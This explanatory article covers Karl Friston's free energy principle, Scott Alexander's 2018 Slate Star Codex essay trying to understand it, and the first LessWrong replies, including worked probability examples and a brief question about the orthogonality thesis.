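# Scott Alexander's 2018 essay on Karl Friston's free energy principle

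## Friston's theory: free energy, perception and action

The free energy principle is a theory in neuroscience and theoretical biology proposed by the British neuroscientist Karl Friston. He holds that any system that persists can be described as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy, and that perceiving, acting and keeping a body alive are all ways of doing this. In March 2018 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published an essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, called "God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy", in which he tried to work out what Friston means. He wanted to know whether the principle implies anything about minds. He ended by asking whether the principle, if right, would disprove the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

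Friston works at University College London and made his name in brain imaging. A speaker biography from Imperial College London credits him with inventing statistical parametric mapping, voxel-based morphometry and dynamic causal modelling, which are methods for analysing brain scans. His theory began in the early 2000s with the argument that the visual cortex works by predicting its own input. By 2006 he had extended the idea to action and to nearly everything the brain does, and by 2012 to every living thing.

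### Surprise and the bound on it

An organism can survive in only a few of the conditions it might encounter. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a mathematical review of the theory, gives the example of a fish, which is typically surrounded by water and breaks down if it spends long outside it. To stay alive, an organism therefore has to avoid observations that are improbable for its kind.

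Stating this precisely requires a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. It consists of a prior p(s), which gives the probability of each state s of the world before any observation, and a likelihood p(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation o if the world is in state s. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. It is zero for a certain observation and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Buckley and colleagues call it "surprisal" to distinguish it from the everyday feeling of surprise.

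Surprise is hard to compute. Finding p(o) means adding up the probability of the observation over every hidden state that could have caused it. The number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of hidden variables, and when the variables are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that may have no exact solution. The same sum is the denominator in Bayes' theorem, so the exact posterior p(s|o), the correct beliefs about the world after the observation, is hard to compute too.

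Statisticians have a way round this called variational Bayes. They choose a simpler distribution q(s) as a best guess at the hidden state, and then adjust it to make the variational free energy F as small as possible:

F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Here it measures how far the current beliefs q(s) are from the exact posterior. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is the surprise. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and equals it exactly when the beliefs match the posterior.

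Each term in this expression for F contains something the organism cannot work out, but the unknown parts cancel. F therefore also equals the average of ln [q(s)/p(s,o)] over the beliefs q(s), where p(s,o) is the prior times the likelihood. An organism with a generative model and a current guess has everything it needs to compute this average. The name "free energy" comes from rewriting F as an average "energy" minus an entropy, which has the same form as Helmholtz's free energy in thermodynamics. The two share only this form, and Friston's quantity cannot be measured in joules.

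### A worked example

Suppose someone looks outside in the morning and wonders whether it rained overnight. The prior probability of rain is 0.3. The probability of wet ground is 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it did not, since a sprinkler or dew could also wet the ground. The overall probability of wet ground is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and its surprise is −ln 0.41, or about 0.89. Dry ground has probability 0.59 and a surprise of about 0.53.

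| Observation | Belief that it rained | Divergence from the posterior | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.30 (the prior, unrevised) | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Wet | 1.00 (certainty) | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.31 |
| Wet | 0.66 (the exact posterior) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Dry | 0.66 (left over from wet ground) | 1.34 | 0.53 | 1.87 |
| Dry | 0.05 (the exact posterior) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

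Seeing wet ground and keeping the old belief gives a free energy of 1.16. Becoming certain is worse, at 1.31, because the evidence does not support certainty. The belief that Bayes' theorem prescribes, 0.27/0.41 or about 0.66, lowers free energy to 0.89. Changing the belief further cannot reduce it, because what remains is the improbability of wet ground itself.

Only a different observation can lower free energy further. *Deep temporal models and active inference*, a paper from Friston's school, makes the general point that beliefs cannot affect outcomes, so action is the only means of reducing surprise. If our observer could arrange to see dry ground, and revised the belief to fit, free energy would fall to 0.53. If the observer saw dry ground but still assigned a probability of 0.66 to rain, free energy would be 1.87, higher than at any earlier point. So perception lowers free energy by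 closing the gap between belief and posterior, and action lowers it by changing what there is to perceive. In this sense Friston can claim that they serve the same end.

The example also shows how limited that claim is so far. Dry ground scores better only because the model gives it a higher probability, whether or not the observer likes it.

### Action as inference

Friston tries to explain purposeful behaviour with active inference, the theory that action, like perception, is inference. An agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers, meaning those to which its model assigns high probability. A single distribution therefore represents both what the agent expects and what it wants.

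In the simplest case, this works like a thermostat. Buckley and colleagues imagine an organism whose model prescribes a certain local temperature. When the organism is somewhere colder, its sensory input doesn't match the model. Because the expectation is fixed, the organism can resolve the mismatch by moving but not by revising its estimate of the temperature. They add that the argument assumes such fixed expectations favour survival, perhaps because evolution selected them. This assumption matters a great deal, since an animal that firmly expected to be somewhere lethal would minimize free energy by going there.

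Planning needs more than this, because a plan's observations have not happened yet. By 2018 Friston and his colleagues scored plans by their expected free energy, averaging over the outcomes each plan would probably bring. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) splits this score into extrinsic and epistemic value. Extrinsic value is high when the plan leads to outcomes that the model considers highly probable, which are the agent's goals. Epistemic value is high when the agent expects the outcomes to change its beliefs about hidden states. The higher the sum of the two, the lower the plan's expected free energy and the more likely the agent is to adopt it.

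The observer at the window illustrates epistemic value. Before opening the curtain, the observer gives rain a probability of 0.3. Looking has a 0.41 chance of revealing wet ground, which would raise that probability to 0.66, and a 0.59 chance of revealing dry ground, which would lower it to 0.05. The epistemic value of looking is the average size of these two shifts, again measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and comes to about 0.23. Leaving the curtain closed has an epistemic value of zero, so the observer will look if their goals favour neither option. *Planning and navigation as active inference*, which appeared in the same month as Alexander's essay, divides epistemic value into "salience", what a plan would reveal about the current state of the world, and "novelty", what it would reveal about how states produce observations.

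Curiosity enters the theory through expected free energy. An agent that only kept its present surprise low would seem to have every reason to stay in a dark room, an objection known as the dark room problem.

### From brains to everything that lasts

All of this could be true only of brains. The extension to life in general rests on a different argument. In its early form, the argument was that a system that did not minimize free energy would drift through ever more scattered states and fall apart, so any system that has not fallen apart must be minimizing free energy. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) concedes that this is "somewhat tautological" and reverses the argument, claiming that any system that exists "will appear to minimize free energy".

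The new version has two conditions. The system must be ergodic, meaning that over a long enough time the share it spends in each state settles to a fixed value, so one can treat these shares as probabilities. It must also have a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. Friston's example is the surface of a cell. In his view, a candle flame has no Markov blanket because the flow of gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside acts on the inside, and active states, through which the inside acts on the outside.

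Given these conditions, the mathematics is mostly standard. Random disturbances keep scattering the system, so if its long-run pattern is stable, something must carry it back, on average, towards the states it occupies most. Those states are by definition unsurprising. Because the inside of the system varies with the outside through the blanket, one can read the internal states as encoding beliefs about the outside. On that reading, the drift of the internal and active states lowers free energy. Friston supports this "heuristic proof" with a simulated primordial soup of small units that affect only their near neighbours. He looks in the soup for a blanket and for behaviour that meets his criteria for life.

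A proof of this kind lets us say only that a cell "appears" to infer the causes of its sensations. It leaves open whether anything in the cell represents those causes or computes anything about them. The meaning of p has also changed, from a model that the observer at the window had and could use to a description of where the cell tends to be. A result about one may not carry over to the other, and much of the later argument about Friston depends on whether it does.

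### The principle, active inference and predictive processing

Readers often conflate three things that Friston's papers discuss together. The free energy principle, the most abstract of the three, is the claim that any system that persists can be treated as minimizing variational free energy, by whatever means. Friston told Martin Fortier and Daniel Friedman in the interview *Of woodlice and men* (2018) that no evidence could disprove the principle, which he likened to the principle of stationary action in physics. He contrasted it with process theories, which are testable hypotheses about how a particular system conforms to the principle.

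Predictive processing is the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its models. Its usual detailed form, predictive coding, is a process theory in which higher levels of the cortex send predictions down and lower levels send back the errors, until the errors are as small as they can be. The predictions mostly concern what is happening now rather than what will happen later. Buckley and colleagues show that if the relevant distributions are bell-shaped and the brain's best guess is sharply peaked, then F reduces, apart from constants, to a sum of squared prediction errors, each divided by twice its variance. Suppose a brain expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and the senses report 26 degrees, with a variance of 2. An estimate of 20 gives a total of 9, and an estimate of 26 gives 4.5. The total is smallest, at 3, when the estimate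 is 24, which is closer to the more reliable source. A network of neurons could find that point by balancing the two errors, which makes the scheme attractive to neuroscientists. But the scheme depends on the assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and Friston told Fortier and Friedman that there are other ways of minimizing free energy.

Active inference, as this report uses the term, is the theory that agents choose their actions by the same kind of inference they use to form beliefs. Someone could accept predictive processing as an account of vision but reject active inference, or accept both but doubt that anything similar applies to bacteria.

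Friston himself does not distinguish these in his usage. He told his interviewers that his group had "taken to referring to the free energy principle as active inference", partly because it sounded less pretentious. Yet in *Active inference*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) use that name for a process theory, and ask whether neuronal responses can be described as a step-by-step descent on free energy. A newcomer who read both could reasonably conclude that active inference cannot be tested by experiment and also that it makes predictions about neurons.

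### Three kinds of claim

The philosophers Stephen Mann, Ross Pain and Michael Kirchhoff later proposed dividing the statements in the free energy literature into mathematical, empirical and general claims, according to what it would take to establish each one.

A mathematical claim is about a formal object, and one can check it without looking at any organism. The claim that free energy is never less than surprise is mathematical, and so are the numbers in the rain example. An empirical claim is about how some real system works, such as the claim that the mammalian visual system runs on prediction errors, and it needs support from experiments. A general claim covers a very wide class of real systems at once. "All living things minimize free energy" is a general claim if it is meant as a statement about living things rather than a theorem about idealized ones.

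They compare it with Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which gives the condition under which selection favours a gene for helping relatives. One can prove the rule within a model of a population, but the proof doesn't establish that the rule holds in real populations or that it explains the behaviour of a given species. Explaining a species' behaviour also requires measuring how closely helper and recipient are related and how helping affects the reproduction of each.

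Friston's claims need the same extra steps, and his papers do not always supply them. For example, the proof that free energy is an upper bound on surprise does not show that organisms use this bound. Surprise plus any non-negative quantity is also an upper bound, so there must be some further reason to choose free energy, based on what brains or cells can compute. The claims about the brain can also draw support from predictive models in neuroscience, which researchers had tested for years before Friston generalized them, while the claims about life had no such record and rested almost entirely on the mathematics.

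## What the essay says: four meanings of free energy, and a doubt

### Why Alexander wrote it

Alexander came to Friston's work through an interest in explaining depression. What he had read on predictive processing offered accounts of autism and schizophrenia but little about mood, so in September 2017 he wrote *Toward A Predictive Theory Of Depression*, a Slate Star Codex post that he labelled "Total wild speculation". He suggested that sadness lowers the brain's confidence in its own predictions. This would help someone whose every venture fails, because they would attempt less, but depression might occur when a biological fault lowers confidence much too far. He said he would wait for real scientists to propose the same thing before believing it too much.

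In February 2018, Clark, Watson and Friston conjectured in *What is mood?* that major depression occurs when the brain is certain that it will meet an uncertain environment. Their argument relied on the free energy principle. Alexander published his essay a week later and gave his wish to understand the principle as his "ulterior motive" for writing it.

Alexander was not alone in finding Friston hard to understand. He quotes an account, from the journal *Neuropsychoanalysis*, of a journal club at Columbia University's psychiatry department. Fifteen brain-imaging researchers, who together held well over $10 million in US government grants, spent an hour and a half on a 2010 paper by Friston. The group included three statisticians and two physicists, but nobody could work out what the paper meant. The organiser then asked a physicist at Princeton, a neurophysiologist at Stanford and a neurobiologist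 at Cold Spring Harbor, who didn't understand it either. Alexander credits only the journal, but the passage very probably comes from Freed (2010), a review in that journal of Friston's paper and several others.

Alexander writes that he would normally have given up at this point. He carried on because so much of the neuroscience that interested him involved Friston, and because the claims made for free energy were so large. People had presented it as the key to the brain's anatomy, an explanation of how life began, and even a real version of psychohistory, the science in Isaac Asimov's novels that forecasts the future of whole civilisations. One of Alexander's examples is slightly unfair. He has Friston calling free energy "a unified brain theory" in 2010, but the title of Friston's paper has a question mark after that phrase.

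Alexander warns that he is "not at all the right person to do this" and promises only the kind of understanding that a popular science article might give. He worked mostly from secondary sources: a guide by Alianna Maren called *How To Read Karl Friston (In The Original Greek)*, a blog post by Wilson and Golonka, a blog called *Observing Ideas*, and conversations with a few neuroscientists. Friston's own words come mainly from his interview with Fortier and Friedman in the *ALIUS Bulletin*. Alexander relied most on the blog of the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, so much of his essay assesses Schwarz's reconstruction of Friston. He concluded from these sources that people use "free energy" in at least four ways.

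### Approximating Bayes

In its narrowest use, free energy is a term in variational Bayes, a shortcut for approximating Bayesian inference. Friston's claim would be that the brain uses this shortcut to combine the output of millions of light receptors with its other senses, memory and reasoning. Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, a post online by 2015, calls this the variational hypothesis about perception. He points out that it could be wrong, since the brain might use one of the other approximations that statisticians have.

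"Minimizing free energy" can also mean approximating Bayesian inference well by any method. Suppose the observer sees wet ground, wonders whether it rained, and imagines a thousand mornings. It rained before 300 of them, and the ground is wet on 270 of those. It didn't rain before the other 700, but the ground is wet on 140 of them anyway. The observer discards the mornings with dry ground, which leaves 410. It rained before 270 of these, so the observer's belief in rain is 0.66, which is the exact posterior. This belief gives a free energy of 0.89, the lowest possible given wet ground, although the observer never calculated free energy.

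Schwarz points out that, in the second use, whatever gets close to the Bayesian answer also gets close to the lowest free energy, so the claim means only that perception is roughly Bayesian. He finds it "a bit misleading" to mention free energy at all in that case. Alexander thinks both uses fit standard predictive processing, and he objects to neither.

### Uncertainty as the only drive

Alexander's doubts begin with motivation. In the ALIUS interview, Friston said that creatures like us act to minimize expected free energy, which means acting to reduce expected surprise "or, more simply, resolve uncertainty". He said that the first thing anyone does on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty. Alexander took him to mean that reducing uncertainty is the only human motive, and a neuroscientist he consulted told him that he had not misread the interview.

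Alexander grants that, in some limited sense, there must be a single motive. When Paris of Troy had to choose between power, fame and sex, some part of his mind must have converted them into a common currency. But Alexander finds it odd to call that currency "uncertainty", a word that already has another meaning.

Friston's summary is less precise here than his mathematics. Expected free energy also depends on preferred outcomes, so a hungry agent can choose a meal even if it will learn nothing from it. There is a single motive only if distance from a preferred outcome counts as a kind of uncertainty.

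Alexander suspects that hunger works this way on Friston's account. The brain "predicts" a mouth full of food, registers an error because the mouth is empty, and removes the error by eating. He thinks a lot of basic neuroscience points to something like this, but he quotes Schwarz at length on why the explanation must be incomplete.

Schwarz gives the example of someone who believes they are probably eating a slice of pizza but senses no pizza. They could remove the mismatch by dropping the belief or by grabbing a slice, and the theory treats these as two ways to the same end. Schwarz calls this "clearly nuts". He argues that people reach for pizza because they know they are not eating it and want to be. If a false belief caused the reaching, something would have to cause the false belief, and it would be a miraculous coincidence if such mistakes mostly concerned things that are pleasant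 or good for us. Some other part of the mind must therefore supply goals. Reaching also requires accurate beliefs about where the arm and the pizza are and what lies between them, so a false belief that the pizza was already in the mouth would make it harder to reach.

Schwarz doubted that Friston meant anything so crude, and he suggested a fix. In his version, one probability distribution represents the agent's beliefs about the present. Another represents what the agent would believe if it had reached its goal, so it gives a high probability to an outstretched arm and the feel of pizza in the fingers. The agent chooses the act that brings the first distribution closest to the second, and it doesn't have to believe that it is already eating. However, the goal now has to come from somewhere, and the agent wants to reach for the pizza only because reaching leads to eating. Schwarz thinks that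 working out such intermediate goals would require encoding the agent's more distant goals and using techniques from control theory.

The repair also leaves the theory with two different quantities to minimize, since the agent fits its beliefs to the evidence in perception and its situation to a target in action. The mathematics is similar, but Schwarz notes that people already knew of the parallels between updating on evidence and maximizing expected utility. He judged the repaired theory "much more plausible, and much less revolutionary".

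His objection refutes the simple version of the theory, in which a single belief about the present must also be a desire. It is weaker against the planning models that Friston's group was using by 2018, which, like the repair, use one quantity for plans and another for beliefs. But those models also bear out Schwarz's claim that the theory stops being absurd once perception and action no longer minimize the same thing.

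### Which uncertainties, and whose surprise?

Alexander was tempted to reject the idea, but part of him felt that curiosity is oddly connected to the other drives. People say they are attracted to someone because he is mysterious. Animals and humans who have lost sexual interest in a familiar partner regain it with a new one, and people who watch a lot of pornography complain that they need stranger and stranger material.

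What he could not explain was why people are so choosy. Many of us would love to know what a relationship with some particular attractive person would be like, and almost nobody cares about the middle letter of the Bible. Epistemic value on its own gets this badly wrong. If all 26 letters seem equally likely, finding out the right one is worth ln 26, or about 3.26, which is fourteen times the 0.23 that our observer gains by opening the curtain. Something other than the amount of uncertainty must decide which questions matter to us, and a theory of motivation would have to include it. (Two of Alexander's readers did look up the answer in Project Gutenberg's King James Version. It has an even number of letters, and the middle two are "er".)

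Fortier and Friedman had put a similar problem to Friston. They cited experiments in which people got the most pleasure from images that were puzzling at first and then suddenly made sense, and less from very clear or very confusing ones. They suggested that people may seek a middle amount of uncertainty. Friston disagreed, replying that there is "only one sweet spot", the minimum of free energy. He said that novelty attracts us because we can reduce the uncertainty it brings, that we get bored when we have nothing left to find out, and that uncertainty nobody can reduce is joyless. His example of this joyless state was a dark room, an awkward choice because he had just used a dark room to show how readily we resolve uncertainty.

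Alexander says he could gather almost nothing from this answer except a reference to Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher. Schmidhuber explains the appeal of science, art and jokes as the pleasure of discovering a hidden order that makes something complicated simple. That would explain the puzzle images, and why nobody enjoys hearing a list of arbitrary numbers. Alexander agrees that this is one of life's great joys, but wonders whether he and Friston are typical in thinking so. He also can't see how sex fits this explanation.

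His other complaint is that much of what he had read slid between two aims, making one's model accurate and keeping one's surprise low. Someone who wants an accurate model will explore as much of the world as possible, but someone who wants little surprise could sit in a dark room, predict more darkness and never be wrong. Alexander admitted that he had not looked properly into what Friston had written about this dark room problem, but he had found nobody who would commit to one aim or the other.

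This shift is easy to make because either better beliefs or less surprising observations lower variational free energy. Friston derives exploration from expected free energy instead, and Alexander quotes him using that term without noting that it is a different quantity.

Three days after the essay, Alexander reviewed the mood paper in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) and had the same difficulty. Clark and colleagues seemed to him to confuse an unpredictable world with a bad one. He noted that winning the lottery should make the world look very unpredictable, yet most winners look pretty happy.

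### Woodlice and body temperature

The remaining use of "free energy" applies to all living things. Friston told his interviewers that he first had the idea at eight, while watching woodlice scurry about in the sun as if looking for shade. After half an hour he realised that they simply moved faster in the sun and slower in the shade, without looking for anything. Alexander asks what woodlice have to do with the rest of it.

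A pattern of movement produces a pattern of probabilities. A woodlouse that keeps crossing equal stretches of sun and shade, and runs four times as fast in the sun, will spend 80% of its time in the shade. Someone who knows this can assign a surprise of 0.22 to finding it in the shade and 1.61 to finding it in the sun. They can then say that its movements keep surprise low, even if the woodlouse has no beliefs about shade and no wish to be there.

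Alexander uses the human body as his example. Of all the possible combinations of temperature and heart rate, a living person stays within a tiny region around 98 degrees Fahrenheit and 70 beats a minute, and dies after straying too far from it. One probability distribution could cover every combination evenly, and another could cover only the survivable ones. Free energy, as he understands it here, is a formal way to describe whatever moves the body from the first distribution to the second. It lets us talk about goal-directed behaviour without assuming that anything has a goal.

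Schwarz gives a more exact version and then criticizes it, in a part of his post that Alexander does not quote. He takes Friston to mean that an organism steers towards the states that organisms of its kind are often in. But common states are not always good ones. Many insects have thousands of young that nearly all die very early, yet the young do not try to die. Mating can be extremely rare, and animals still seek it out. Evolution should produce organisms that pursue what helps them reproduce, whether or not it is typical. Counting only the insects that survive would resolve the first example but not the second. Body temperature makes the theory look better than it is, because the usual temperature also happens to be the healthy one.

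### Could anything count against it?

Alexander quotes Friston's admission that the principle "cannot be falsified" and has little use except for asking whether measurable systems conform to it. Alexander then asks whether this means we don't have psychohistory after all. One of the neuroscientists who claimed to half-understand Friston had told him to see free energy more as an elegant way of looking at things than as a scientific theory.

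Alexander's quotation stops just before Friston contrasts the principle with testable hypotheses such as predictive coding. Friston mentioned rivals to predictive coding that the evidence had not supported well, including theories in which the brain draws samples from the posterior, much as our observer did with imagined mornings. He also credited Stewart Shipp with a prediction that nobody had yet confirmed: no principal cell in the cortex sends messages both up and down the hierarchy at the same time. So Friston does expect experiments to decide many of the claims made under the name of free energy.

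Friston was less forthcoming about the principle itself. He told Fortier and Friedman that calling a framework falsifiable is a "category error", and that in any case the hypothesis that "a hypothesis is falsifiable" is itself not falsifiable. He said this reply usually keeps people quiet. One of Alexander's readers objected, proposing a rival framework in which invisible gremlins operate the brain and asking why Friston's was any better. Another reader answered that we should judge frameworks by whether they help us make good theories and predictions. That seems the right standard. Physicists cannot refute the principle of stationary action by itself either, but they can use it to predict how a particular pendulum or planet will move once they have described that system. Friston's principle needs a generative model in the same way, and the experiment then tests the model.

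The doubt therefore applies more to some of the ideas Alexander collected than to others. It hardly affects the claim that the brain uses variational Bayes, because that claim could turn out to be false. The broader claim that the brain is roughly Bayesian is harder to test. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 both before and after seeing wet ground has made a mistake if they think rain makes wet ground more likely, but not if they think wet ground is equally likely with or without rain. Experimenters have to establish what people believed beforehand, because otherwise almost any answer would count as Bayesian.

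If "uncertainty" has its ordinary meaning, the claim that our only motive is to reduce it is testable and looks false, as the Bible example suggests. Friston's defenders could protect the claim by treating every unsatisfied want as an uncertainty, but then we could no longer use it to predict what anyone will want. The account of homeostasis is the most vulnerable to this objection, because if the states an organism usually occupies are unsurprising by definition, no observation could reveal an organism that regularly seeks surprise.

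Schwarz concluded that the principle is "far too unspecific" to support an interesting unified theory of cognition. One can accept that living things keep themselves in typical states and still hold almost any view of how they see or decide. This is a more serious problem for Friston than unfalsifiability, because he claims to have unified these subjects, which requires them to share more than a word and some similar equations.

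### Two endings

Alexander nevertheless tried to connect these ideas. He proposed that perception and cognition make our models match the world, action makes the world outside the body match our models, and homeostasis makes the inside of the body match them. Even bacteria do something like homeostasis, so he argued that all life is "really just doing one thing – minimizing free energy – in four different ways", though he added, "Or something." This clearly summarizes what Friston hopes to show, but Alexander did not answer Schwarz's argument, which he had just quoted, that perception and action minimize different quantities.

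He also left two versions of his verdict, both ending with "Somebody please help?" On Slate Star Codex, he wonders whether the theory is useful, a cool philosophical way of looking at the world, something in between, or "maybe a meaningless way of looking at the world". The copy of Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018) on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, is milder. There he is unsure whether the theory is useful to know or just a cool way of looking at things, and he doesn't raise the possibility that it is meaningless. The LessWrong text also has a grammatical slip that the blog version lacks, so it is probably the earlier draft, and Alexander seems to have grown more doubtful as he revised.

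Alexander's closing question was about the orthogonality thesis, and he addressed it to "machine ethics researchers" on the blog and to the members of his subreddit in the other copy. If the free energy principle were right, perhaps nobody could build a working brain with any goal except reducing free energy. Even a paperclip maximizer, the hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips, might have to begin by minimizing uncertainty and acquire its interest in paperclips later "as a hack". The question depends on the idea that reducing uncertainty is the one basic drive, since a brain that merely approximates Bayesian reasoning could have any goal. Alexander ended by asking whether it would change anything if the paperclips came second.

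## The first replies: goals as probabilities, the dark room and orthogonality

Alexander's request for help eventually drew 44 comments on LessWrong, several from people who worked on AI alignment or knew the mathematics Friston uses. The commenters had to settle what kind of thing the principle is before anyone could answer the question about paperclips.

### A theory or a language?

A commenter called jamii had already tried to apply the theory to a standard test problem, the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with different, unknown payout rates, and has to divide the available pulls between finding out which machine is best and playing the one that looks best so far. jamii had pressed Friston for an explanation after a guest lecture, then spent several days reading his papers. Few of them had concrete examples, jamii found, and those often skipped important parts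 of the maths. Friston did not seem to have released the code for his game-playing simulations. jamii leaned towards "the emperor has no clothes", but might regain interest if someone produced a working program for a problem like the bandit.

Such programs now exist. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) has public code, with notebooks for its figures, and compares active inference with two established bandit algorithms, with both fixed and switching payout rates. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) describes the smallest model that could count as an active inference agent, for the same kind of problem. The agent treats the outcome it wants as if it had already happened and infers which action led to it. Suppose three machines pay out 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and the agent starts out equally likely to play any of them.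 Given a win, the probabilities that it played each machine are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. The agent can now play the most probable machine, which wins 80% of the time, or pick a machine at random with those probabilities, which wins 62% of the time. This example shows how inference can select an action, but it skips the hard part of the problem, learning the payout rates, because the agent already knows them.

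The programs are the worked examples that jamii complained nobody could produce. jamii had also noticed that Friston's papers did not all implement the same model, and Eli Sennesh, a doctoral student in a lab allied to Friston's branch of neuroscience, replied that this was exactly right. Sennesh thought that almost any program that does variational inference and includes actions among the things it adjusts implements the principle "in some way". He compared the principle to supervised learning, in which engineers train a model to reduce its error on labelled examples. Someone who decides to use supervised learning still has to choose a network and find the labels, just as someone who decides to minimize free energy still has to write down a generative model.

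Sennesh meant this partly as a defence, but it supports less than Friston claims, because learning the grammar of a language tells us very little about what people have written in it. Sennesh also complained that Friston's papers often contain models with very different empirical content, and that Friston "kinda pretends they're all the same" because variational inference optimizes them all. Sennesh had presented some of this material a year earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment group in California, and reported that everyone there was as confused as Alexander.

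### Goals as probabilities

Alexander had written on Tumblr that he did not understand even how a probability distribution could equal a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible world according to how much an agent wants it. He asked what distribution would mean "maximize paperclips", and how probable worlds with 5, 10 or 200 paperclips should be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said that this part was easy. If U(w) is the utility of world w, its probability is

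P(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding to a world's utility therefore multiplies its probability. Christiano suggested that each extra paperclip might make a world 10% more probable. A world with 10 paperclips is then 1.6 times as probable as one with 5, and a world with 200 is about 73 million times as probable as one with 10. For an agent that really wanted paperclips, each one might double the probability. There has to be some limit, because otherwise the weights of ever larger hoards would add up to infinity and no Z would work. Sennesh accordingly applied the conversion to bounded utility functions.

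Christiano claimed that maximizing expected log probability under this distribution is the same as maximizing expected utility. He was right, because ln P(w) is U(w) minus ln Z, and Z is the same whatever the agent does. But a commenter, vV_Vv, objected that the two could differ, using an example with two actions. The figures below reconstruct that example with simpler utilities and are not vV_Vv's own. Action A produces a good state 99% of the time, and action B does so 50% of the time. The good state has a utility of 1 and the bad state 0, so the goal distribution gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

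| Way of scoring | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.50 | A |
| Expected log probability (higher is better) | −0.32 | −0.81 | A |
| KL divergence of outcomes from goal (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.12 | B |
| The same divergence, with utilities multiplied by 5 | 0.001 | 1.81 | A |

Minimising the divergence favours B because B's outcomes are more random. The divergence equals the expected log probability with its sign reversed, minus the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. B's outcomes have an entropy of 0.69 and A's only 0.06, and this difference outweighs B's worse expected log probability. In standard decision theory, multiplying every utility by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged, but here it reverses the choice, as would any multiplier above about 1.3.

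vV_Vv's own calculation averaged over the goal distribution instead of over the outcomes, which is not what Christiano had proposed, and vV_Vv granted that averaging the other way favours A. The objection works better against Friston. His planning models add epistemic value to extrinsic value, and if the agent will see exactly which state it ends up in, the epistemic value of an action is the entropy of its outcomes. B then wins because the agent gets credit for learning how a coin toss came out, when it had no need to toss the coin.

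Christiano conceded that his formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy. He said that predicting behaviour requires preferences and also a "temperature", a number for how sharply the probability concentrates on the best outcomes. Sennesh thought this was one of the theory's merits, because it measures exploration and exploitation in the same units, so the trade-off between them follows once someone has fixed how concentrated the goal is. Concentrating the goal doesn't completely solve the problem, though. With utilities of 5 and 0, the goal gives the good state a probability of 0.993. An action that guaranteed the good state would have a divergence of 0.007, which is worse than A's 0.001, so the agent would choose A and its 1% chance of failure over the guaranteed good state.

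A reader using the name Bird Concept had noticed the same oddity. Someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not three apples for every orange. Sennesh answered with an argument about prices and lotteries, but the reader's worry is justified if the agent minimizes divergence. Under Christiano's formula, such an agent would aim for apples 88% of the time, while one that maximized expected log probability would always take the apple. So a goal can be expressed as a probability distribution without any loss, but whether the agent behaves like an ordinary utility maximizer depends on what it does with the distribution.

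### Acting on optimistic beliefs

Christiano also thought that people were using "minimizing prediction error" for two different procedures. In the first, an agent translates its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts its beliefs to reduce prediction error, and then does whatever it believes it will do. Christiano considered this equivalent to forming beliefs and separately acting to get what one wants, so that the optimistic beliefs were "just an implementation detail". In the second, an agent plans ahead so that its future observations will be easy to predict, which might lead it to read a textbook or to lock itself in a dark room.

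Christiano warned that evidence for optimistic beliefs is not evidence for this kind of planning. For example, some neuroscientists think the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, after which reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true. If experiments confirmed this, we would know more about how motor commands work, but not whether the person raised the arm to make the future more predictable or to hail a taxi. Christiano guessed that Friston meant the planning version and was sceptical of it, though he said his doubts came from watching humans, not from knowledge of the field.

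The philosophers Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum later drew a similar distinction within the literature. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, they separate "optimistic" predictive processing, in which stubborn predictions of good outcomes drive action, from "preference" predictive processing, in which the agent scores plans by expected free energy. They date the latter to a 2015 paper by Friston's group. Its usual version keeps the agent's beliefs about how the world works in one set of tables and its preferred outcomes in another. They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Friston's school calls the preferences "prior beliefs", but Junker and colleagues argue that something which guides choice and does not change with evidence about the world is a desire.

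Christiano was therefore right that Friston had planning in mind, but he missed that the plans aimed at preferred outcomes. An agent that plans this way is much closer to the agent of ordinary decision theory than one that only tries to make its future predictable.

### The dark room

jamii had found an answer to the dark room problem in one of Friston's papers. Friston says that his colleagues' usual objection is "absolutely right" in one sense, and "a nice description of going to bed". But nobody can stay there for long, because thirst and low blood sugar soon bring surprising sensations.

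Alexander replied in the thread that he could easily imagine a world where everyone truly wanted to rest in bed and grudgingly did what was needed to stay alive, but that it would look very different from ours. jamii agreed, and thought it sounded much like depression. Alexander's reply is a good one, because Friston explains why people get up for breakfast but not why they go dancing after dinner, when they are neither hungry nor thirsty.

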